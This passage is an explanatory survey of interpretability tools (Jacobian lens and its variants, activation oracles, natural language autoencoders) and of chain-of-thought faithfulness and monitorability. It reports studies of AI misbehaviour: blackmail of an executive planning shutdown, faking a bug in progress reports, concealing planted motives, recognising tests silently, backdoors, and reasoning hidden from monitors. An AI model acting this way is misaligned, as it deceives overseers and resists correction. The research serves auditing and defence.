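which turns (0, 1) into (1, 0), and the lens finds "Texas". If $J_\ell$ leaves every vector unchanged, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens.

Computing the matrices takes one backward pass for each number in the final stream, as *anthropic s j lens a research engineer s analysis* explains. Each pass gives one row of every layer's matrix. A stream of 4,096 numbers and 1,000 prompts requires about four million backward passes, though a computer can run many of them together. Reading an activation afterwards takes a single matrix multiplication.

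### The same derivative as a saliency map

Without the normalisation, the lens's score for a word $w$ is

$$u_w \cdot (J_\ell h_\ell) = (J_\ell^\top u_w) \cdot h_\ell,$$

where $u_w$ is the word's row of the unembedding matrix. The vector $J_\ell^\top u_w$ is the average gradient of the word's score with respect to the activation, so the lens computes gradient times input with an averaged gradient. Researchers also treat this vector as the word's own direction in the model. The table compares the calculation with the saliency map that Simonyan and colleagues drew in 2013.

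| | 2013 saliency map | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Score of one class | Scores of all words, now and later |
| Gradient with respect to | Pixels | The residual stream at one layer |
| Where the gradient applies | At the image being explained | On average over many positions and prompts |
| What happens to the gradient | Keep its absolute size | Multiply it by the activation |
| Result | A score for each pixel | A ranked list of words |

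The saliency map scores the parts of a readable input, while the lens describes the content of an unreadable vector.

### Why average over contexts?

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to output a word when a direction is active with how the model uses that direction in this context. Suppose a direction represents spiders. The table gives invented figures for how much slightly strengthening that direction would raise the scores of three words in different contexts.

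| Context | "spider" | "eight" | "silk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question about the animal's legs | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A question about what it spins | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| A story set in a garden | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The first context alone would rank "eight" first, because the model is about to use the concept to count legs, but the average ranks "spider" first. With a thousand prompts, the contribution from uses that occur in only a few contexts shrinks much further, while a disposition that most contexts share keeps its size.

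The Jacobian lens keeps the gradients' signs when averaging, unlike Zurada and colleagues' method, so much of what is specific to one context cancels out. But this can also hide directions that matter in every context. If a direction raises a word's score in half of all contexts and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, its average effect is zero. Ostrow and colleagues found that the lens favours directions whose effects grow from layer to layer and stay consistent across positions and contexts. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tests predictions about such effects in toy models, varying their size and their consistency over time and across contexts.

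*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) alters the gradient calculation so that the Jacobian for one input almost exactly reproduces the model's prediction for that input. The Jacobian lens is less accurate, but its map works on any prompt.

### Swapping words inside the model

A readable list of words could still be irrelevant to what the model does next. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activation and left the rest unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

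They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the original. The swap made the replacement's answer the model's top answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Swapping "spider" took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answers directly. If the swap worked only because the "spider" direction contains some of the direction for "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

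Another experiment tested whether any direction for the same concept would work as well as the lens directions. For each unspoken step, the researchers found a direction without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied that step and subtracting the average for all the steps. They split this direction into two parts: a combination of 25 lens directions, which held roughly 10–15% of the variance, and the remainder. On 90 questions, swapping the lens part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, and swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time. When they swapped the remainder but held the concept's lens directions at their original values, the answer changed as intended only 6% of the time, so most of the remainder's effect also passed through the lens directions.

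Only some uses of a concept depend on these lens directions. In a test with eight passages, the researchers replaced the direction for the passage's language with the direction for another language, such as "Spanish" with "French". The model then almost always answered for the new language when asked to name the passage's language or a famous author who wrote in it. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue a Spanish passage. In a broader test on Sonnet 4.5, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position over a wide range of layers, except those for words the model was likely to say next. Accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification barely changed.

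Gurnee and colleagues call the lens directions and their sparse combinations the J-space, and compare it to the "global workspace" in a theory of consciousness. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache see several close similarities between the two. Gurnee and colleagues take no position in their paper on whether models have experiences.

The lens is also useful for testing a model's behaviour. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. While the model read the e-mails, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers removed a set of directions for words like "fake" and "scenario", the share of runs in which the model stated that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180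 runs. Its good behaviour therefore depended partly on recognising the test, although it still declined to blackmail the executive in the great majority of runs.

### What the lens misses

The lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so it can show only concepts that fit in a single token. "Prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to realise that they belong together. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the method to longer expressions. The lens also lists tokens such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model relates them. Gurnee and colleagues report that some readouts make no sense.

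Lens directions account for at most about 10% of the variance in activations, so the lens is a poor choice for describing a model completely, and it might miss a bad behaviour that has become automatic. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* calls the lens an imperfect approximation and says it would not be surprising if it failed to help in any given investigation. The review also says that basically no existing interpretability method can be relied on to help in a given investigation, and that auditors could come to use lenses regularly because they are easier to make than autoencoders.

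A more basic limit is that gradients describe the effect of small changes, but the lens applies them to a whole activation. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) describes the lens as a first-order approximation of the function that maps an activation to the average of the later final-layer vectors, and attributes the lens's failure in early layers to the approximation's error. Many nonlinear steps follow an early layer, so a single matrix approximates the rest of the model less accurately there.

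In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. The lens may be failing there, or those layers may contain no words for it to read. To get evidence that did not depend on the lens, Gurnee and colleagues blended the embeddings of two country names in different proportions. In early layers, the activation shifted smoothly with the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. The activations therefore start to behave differently near the depth where the lens starts to work, but this does not show that earlier layers contain no words to read.

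### Cleaner gradients: the R-lens and the J++ lens

The blog post *r lens making j lens more faithful on early layers* attributes the J-lens's weaker faithfulness on early layers to its gradients. Errors can build up as backpropagation passes through dozens of layers, so the R-lens replaces some steps of the backward pass with rules from relevance propagation, much as RelP does for attribution patching. It uses the rules already described for normalisation layers, activation functions and products, applying the product rule where an MLP layer multiplies two branches together.

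Replacing an activation function's slope with its ratio of output to input can even change the sign of a step. For example, many models use the activation function $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. At $z = -2$, its slope is −0.09 but the ratio is 0.12. The replacement doesn't change the averaging or the final readout.

For the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" by layer 2, while the Jacobian lens didn't show it until layer 14. Across five kinds of test, including two-step questions and misspelled words, the R-lens put the expected concept in its top ten more often than the Jacobian lens did on every model except the smallest dense model and the smallest mixture-of-experts model. The advantage was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

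The post concludes that early layers do contain readable concepts. That seems right, but finding "Japan" at "sushi" may show only that the model has looked up a common association, not that it has begun to work out the capital. Removing the directions provides stronger evidence. On 30 two-step questions, removing the R-lens direction for the intermediate concept usually hurt accuracy much more than removing the Jacobian lens direction. This was also true in most models when the researchers changed only the first half of the layers. Some of this difference could arise because the R-lens direction makes up more of the activation, so removing it takes more away.

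In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey trace part of the noise to particular positions in the text, whose gradients corrupt the average. Their J++ lens groups the activations at each layer into clusters and computes a separate Jacobian for each one. It then combines them:

$$J^{++}_\ell = \sum_i w_{\ell,i}\,J_{\ell,i}.$$

The learned weights $w_{\ell,i}$ mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. The J++ lens also uses the R-lens's backward pass and filters out spurious words. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, it uses eight clusters and learns the weights from questions with a known intermediate step, such as "heart" in a question about the number of chambers in the organ that pumps blood.

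In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, the J++ lens found such steps more reliably than the other two lenses. But because it uses labelled questions, it loses one advantage of the original, which used no examples of what a good readout should contain. Choosing weights that produce expected words could also make readouts more plausible without making them more faithful.

Petrowitsch and colleagues gave models backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on. They then used lenses to translate how each model's weights differed from the original model's into words. In all 12 settings, the J++ lens ranked a word for the hidden behaviour higher than the logit lens did, and in 11 it put such a word in the top ten. The results were mixed when they compared activations instead of weights.

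### Is it just gradient attribution again?

The Jacobian lens uses an old calculation, and Gurnee and colleagues themselves place it in the tradition of gradient attribution. A sceptic could therefore say that the lens only repackages that method. Hernandez and colleagues had also already averaged Jacobians to build maps for single relations, such as one from "Miles Davis" to "trumpet". The lens shares gradient attribution's saturation problem, so it may underrate a direction that is already strongly active in most contexts.

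But the old calculation is now used to answer a different question. A saliency map scores only the words in the Dallas prompt, so it can't show "Texas", whereas a lens can show the word without anyone having to suggest it first. The swaps then test whether the word matters by measuring their effect directly instead of predicting it from a gradient. This is much better evidence than early saliency maps had, though a lens readout without such a test is still only a suggestion.

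Another objection is that the structure follows from training. Models learn by predicting words, so they must have directions that make words more likely, and a method that looks for such directions will find them. Gurnee and colleagues accept that some link between the lens and what a model says follows from the lens's definition. The results on unspoken steps were less predictable, because a model could have got from webs to eight legs without using a direction that makes it more likely to say "spider".

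If training on words creates the structure, training a model to say different things should also change how it reasons silently. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 mid-task, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on written reflections based on ethical principles. They did not ask it to reflect in the later tests. In one test, they used 27 transcripts in which an agent had faked a software bug, and scored the model's progress reports from 0 for openly admitting the bug was fake to 1 for presenting it as real. Training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 lens directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised it back to 0.22, but had no effect on the untrained model. In a second test of deception, removing such directions undid only part of the improvement, so the training had also changed something else.

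### Results on open models

Anthropic's experiments used its own closed models, but anyone can compute the lens for a model whose weights they have. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* demonstrates it with the spider question on Qwen, an open model. *JLence*, a reimplementation for Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models, checked its Jacobians by changing activations slightly and running the model, and the results agreed to within about 1–2%. This confirms that the calculation is correct but doesn't establish what the readouts mean. The R-lens comparisons are more informative about the readouts, because the ordinary Jacobian lens also found unspoken steps in several open models, though later than the R-lens did.

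*j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, by a self-described beginner, reports the clearest negative result. On GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's own next word in all 11 layers tested. On GPT-2 medium, it did better in only one of 23 layers, by a negligible margin. This test does not suit the Jacobian lens well, since Gurnee and colleagues found that even in Claude it rarely shows the next word before the final layers. But the Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting each of the next five words, which its definition suggests it should be good at. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, it gave these words probabilities thousands of times lower than the logit lens did.

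The replication used at most 150 text sequences instead of 1,000, though going from 30 to 150 hardly changed the results. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text improved the average rank in early layers by a factor of about 20, which fits Ayonrinde and Lindsey's view that a few noisy positions can spoil the average. The logit lens still did better, but it works unusually well on GPT-2, and the largest model tested had only 355 million parameters, so the result is weak evidence about larger models. For small models, the simpler logit lens may be the better choice.

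## Explanations written by a language model

Language models can write explanations in sentences, which can describe how words are related, while a lens only lists the words. The older saliency research has no equivalent because classifiers output only class scores. Researchers have either trained one model to describe another model's internals or asked a model to explain itself.

A written explanation can address the exact question someone asks, but it may be false. To rely on it, we must assume that the model writing it has access to the relevant facts about the computation, that its training has made it tend to report them, and that it doesn't fill gaps with plausible text. Backpropagation gives the exact slope of the output without these assumptions, but the slope may not answer the question, as with the saturating function at (1, 1).

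### Automatic descriptions of neurons

People used to name neurons by reading the texts that activated them most, which is impractical for hundreds of thousands of neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 for this task instead. In the first step, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe in *Automated Interpretability*, a model receives a sequence of tokens with the neuron's activation on each and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then uses only the description to predict the neuron's activations on a piece of text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

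Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on "lemon" and "lime" and 0 on "apple" and "chair". The description "words for fruit" wrongly predicts 10 for "apple", so its score is 0.58. If the test text didn't contain "apple", the description would get a perfect score of 1. A high score therefore shows only that the description fits the test text.

OpenAI's announcement of the work reports descriptions for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Just over 1,000 of them, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. The announcement also notes that the descriptions cover what activates a neuron but not what the neuron does next. For example, a neuron that responds to full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or might count sentences.

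*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether a neuron responded to all texts about the described concept and to no others, and whether changing the neuron changed how the model used that concept. Even GPT-4's highest-confidence descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model used the described concepts.

*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) takes a newer approach that doesn't use the example texts. It trains a language model to describe a sparse autoencoder's feature when researchers insert the feature's direction into the model's own activations.

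### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by further training a copy of the model they want to study. The oracle's prompt contains a question and a placeholder for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, they add the activation $v$ to the stream vector $h$ at the placeholder, rescaled to the same length as $h$:

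$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

With the Dallas prompt, a researcher could insert the stream vector from the word "is" and ask which US state it concerns.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples with known answers. These included questions about instructions given to the model, yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether its sentiment was positive, and requests for the words just before or after the activations. They tested the oracles on quite different tasks. In one, 20 models had each learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another, a model followed a coded instruction without revealing it, and the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

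An oracle can also answer correctly without using any information about how the model processes a text. Activations often contain enough to reconstruct much of the preceding text, so the oracle could recover the text and answer from that. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on some tasks, descriptions of activations add nothing to what the describing model could get from the original input. The secret-word test avoids this problem because the word isn't in the prompt. The coded-instruction result is weaker evidence, since the instruction is in the prompt.

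Oracles also invent details and give answers too vague to check. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, trace some of this to training questions whose answers were hard to find in the activations, which rewarded guessing. They wrote new questions by splitting a model's written reasoning in two and asking the oracle about the second part, given activations from the first. Together with other changes, the new questions raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

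Bauer and colleagues also found a simple way to filter out bad answers by asking the same question ten times. On the secret-word task, 46.6% of unfiltered answers were right. Keeping only the cases where at least eight answers agreed left 19.4% of the cases, and 94.3% of those were right. This doesn't catch errors that the oracle makes consistently, though, and they say their improved oracles still frequently make up details.

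### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles need training questions with known answers, but nobody knows the full contents of an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, get around this by training two models at Anthropic to translate activations into English and back. The procedure has four steps:

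1. Run the target model on some text and record its residual stream vector $h$ at one layer and position.
2. Insert $h$ into the prompt of a second model, the verbaliser, in place of one token's embedding. The verbaliser writes four or five short passages describing it.
3. Give only this description to a third model, the reconstructor, which produces a vector $\hat{h}$.
4. Measure the squared distance $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$ and train the verbaliser and reconstructor to reduce it.

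The verbaliser is a copy of the target model, and the reconstructor is a copy that stops at the layer where the researchers recorded $h$. The reconstructor learns by ordinary backpropagation. A gradient can't pass through the verbaliser's choice of words, so the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions that lead to better reconstructions more likely.

Nothing in this objective requires readable English. Language models are not trained to take an activation in place of an embedding, so an untrained verbaliser writes nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries of the text before each activation. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these summaries and was instructed to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. A penalty then kept the verbaliser's writing close to this style. In early experiments without the summaries,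 some runs degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

The researchers measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean of } \|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\text{mean of } \|h - \bar{h}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. For three Claude models, training on the summaries typically gave 0.3 to 0.4, and the full training reached 0.6 to 0.8.

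One early use was to find out why a version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and before the prompt contained any plausible cue such as "vodka". This suggested a fault in the training data, and researchers then found training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language.

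### Auditing with the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method more systematically with an auditing game, in which researchers plant a hidden motive in a model and an investigator tries to find it. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained on text about a fictional study from Oxford. The study listed 52 preferences, such as including chocolate in recipes, supposedly shared by reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal why.

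The investigator was an AI agent, and it won if it discovered that the model was exploiting known flaws in reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with the descriptions won 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data. Agents without the descriptions won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

This is a real improvement, but the agents still failed in at least 85% of runs. The verbaliser also began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained knowledge of the fictional study, and it may have recalled the study from them instead of reading it from an activation. The clue would help an auditor either way, but this possibility makes it weaker evidence that the method reads activations accurately. When agents could search the pretraining data, which included the fictional study,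 searching worked well and the descriptions gave no benefit.

The researchers also looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised safety tests without saying so. They took descriptions at 50 random positions in each response and flagged the response if any description referred to a test. In a test of destructive actions during coding, they flagged 16% of responses, although the model never mentioned being tested. On a standard coding benchmark the figure was 26%, and in real conversations it was below 1%.

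No one can check these figures against what the model represented. Instead, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the prompts more realistic, and flags became less frequent or stayed the same. They also added a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations, and flags became more frequent. Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that an activation that merely registers artificial-sounding prompts would respond the same way. The experiments support the claim that the descriptions track some difference between tests and real use, but they are weaker support for the more specific claim that the model has concluded it is in a test.

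### Does accurate reconstruction show that the text is true?

To reconstruct an activation, a description must contain enough information to identify it. Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can do this while being wrong about what the activation does. Suppose a reconstructor responds only to the word "Texas". These two descriptions of an activation from the Dallas prompt would then get the same score:

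- The model has found Texas and will use it to choose a capital.
- The model has found Texas and will ignore it.

Replacing "Texas" with "California" inside the model, as Lindsey and colleagues did, would show which is right. The reconstruction score can't.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions to measure how much each one contributed to reconstruction. Deleting true claims about the input text increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, though the results were noisy. Among false claims, deleting those related to the text increased the error more than deleting unrelated ones. For a passage about Korean history, for example, one description named a historical source that the passage did not mention. Such a claim can help the reconstructor by pointing to the right subject. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training,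 so better reconstruction did not make the descriptions more accurate. All the claims in this experiment concerned the input text, and claims about the model's processing are much harder to check.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, replacing them with false alternatives instead of deleting them. Reconstruction was good, at 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it depended on only about 2% of the claims. The 2% is a lower bound, because in a control where the activation was known to encode a topic, a similar test detected the topic only 28% of the time. If that rate applied to the claims, the true share would still be only about 7%. The reconstruction score stayed high after paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to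 reflect the general subject of the text.

A verbaliser and reconstructor can also develop a private code. Dingeto trained small pairs on artificial texts whose contents were fully known. In all five standard runs, the verbaliser wrote some false statements that its reconstructor had learned to use as signals. A separately trained reconstructor mostly ignored them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of private codes in their autoencoders, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction. But that test can't rule out codes made of false statements, since a good paraphrase preserves a statement's meaning.

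Dingeto's remedy is to train the target model itself so that a simple probe can read chosen facts from its activations. In a small language model, this training made an independent probe much more reliable at distinguishing true claims from false ones. The method works only for facts chosen in advance. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) instead aims to reduce false claims by training the describing model to favor accurate descriptions.

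Better evidence comes from tests that don't depend on reconstruction. According to the descriptions, Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end a couplet with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description to refer to a mouse instead, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. The new rhyme appeared about half the time. In another experiment, a user asked for odd numbers, but the model gave even ones, which its instructions rewarded. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers more common, even though the edit didn't mention them.

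Šekrst and Geld accept that the activations in these experiments affect the output, but say it remains open whether "belief" is the right word for them. Models with planted secrets provide another check. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) described in words how the activations of a model with a secret word differed from those of the original model, and recovered the word for most of their test models.

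An accurate reconstruction is reasonable evidence that a description has the right subject, but weak evidence for any particular claim in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give similar advice. They read the descriptions for themes, give more weight to claims that recur at several positions, and confirm important findings by other methods.

The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing every position in a transcript becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens.

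### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. This text helps a model solve hard problems, and it looks like a ready-made explanation.

Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, showed that a model's explanation can leave out what decided its answer. They added biases to multiple-choice prompts, for example by making "A" the right answer in every worked example or by having the user suggest an answer. On 13 reasoning tasks, accuracy fell by as much as 36%. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 wrote plausible arguments for the biased answers and almost never mentioned the bias.

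Reasoning models, which are specially trained to work through problems, do better but still omit a great deal. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues put hints about the answer into prompts and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are several generations old, so the rates for current models may be quite different.

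These experiments show that the written reasoning left out something that mattered, because the researchers know that the hint affected the answer. They don't show that the rest of the reasoning was irrelevant. Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested that possibility by cutting the reasoning short or inserting errors, and found that the answer often stayed the same. Written steps may matter more on problems that a model can't solve without them.

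People also give convincing reasons that can't be right. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces and the researchers secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. The researchers could detect the error only because they had a separate record of the choice, just as Chen and colleagues knew which hints had changed an answer.

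### Self-explanations and saliency scores

A model can also produce its own saliency map when asked to score the words in its prompt. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, asked ChatGPT to classify the sentiment of film reviews and score each word's importance. These self-explanations did about as well as occlusion and LIME on tests of faithfulness, but often differed from them on which words mattered.

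Those tests measure the effect of removing words, which is also how occlusion and LIME compute their scores, so it is somewhat impressive that the self-explanations did about as well. But sentiment is an easy case. A model could do well by guessing that "terrible" matters in a review, as anyone could without knowing how that model works. On longer texts, where such guesses are harder, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that their version of LIME beat DeepSeek-V3's rankings of its own input.

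### Can models report their own activations?

Researchers can rule out guessing by changing a model's activations and asking the model about the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, published by Anthropic in October 2025, Lindsey added the direction for a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.

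Researchers who add a concept's direction to a model's activations know what the model should report, as they do with planted shortcuts. But the added direction also makes the model more likely to say the concept's name, so naming it isn't enough to show that the model detected the change. The model sometimes reported an injected thought before it had written anything related to the concept, which is stronger evidence. This shows that models can sometimes report an unusual activation, but not that they can explain how an ordinary activation led to an answer.

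If introspection gives a model special access to its own activations, the model should describe them better than other models can, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models trained to explain their own internals generally did so better than other models trained to explain those internals, even when the other models were more capable. However, *Faithful Activation Verbalization* reports that a model with 4 billion parameters described the activations of larger models better than describers built from those larger models did. The right training may therefore matter more than any special access.

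Access is also not enough if a model tends to hide what it knows. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that anyone could ask a model whether a conversation looked like a test, but a deceptive model might lie. The question could also lead it to combine clues it had not used earlier. They hypothesise that a verbaliser might be honest even where the target model wouldn't be, because the verbaliser's training rewards complete descriptions. However, Dingeto's private codes show that the same reward can produce false statements.

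### Reasoning that models don't write down

Chains of thought have been useful for monitoring because models often had to write out intermediate steps to solve hard problems, but this is becoming less necessary. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) found that adding meaningless tokens before the answer raised some models' accuracy by up to 13 percentage points, even though the text contained no reasoning.

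In September 2026, Constantin reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers were concerned that OpenAI's Astra reasons less in visible text. Two months later, OpenAI published a study of what causes such changes, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026). It found that models with lower perplexity, meaning they predict text better after their initial training, reason better without written steps. Some changes to the architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but conclude that more intelligent models will become harder to monitor through their written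 reasoning.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and asks all the leading laboratories to publish their figures. Since every laboratory tries to lower perplexity, the trend is likely to continue unless they change course deliberately.

Bauer and colleagues expect activation oracles to be most valuable for reasoning that happens inside the model and never appears as text. An oracle's mistakes about this reasoning are also the hardest to catch, because there are no written steps to compare with its answer.
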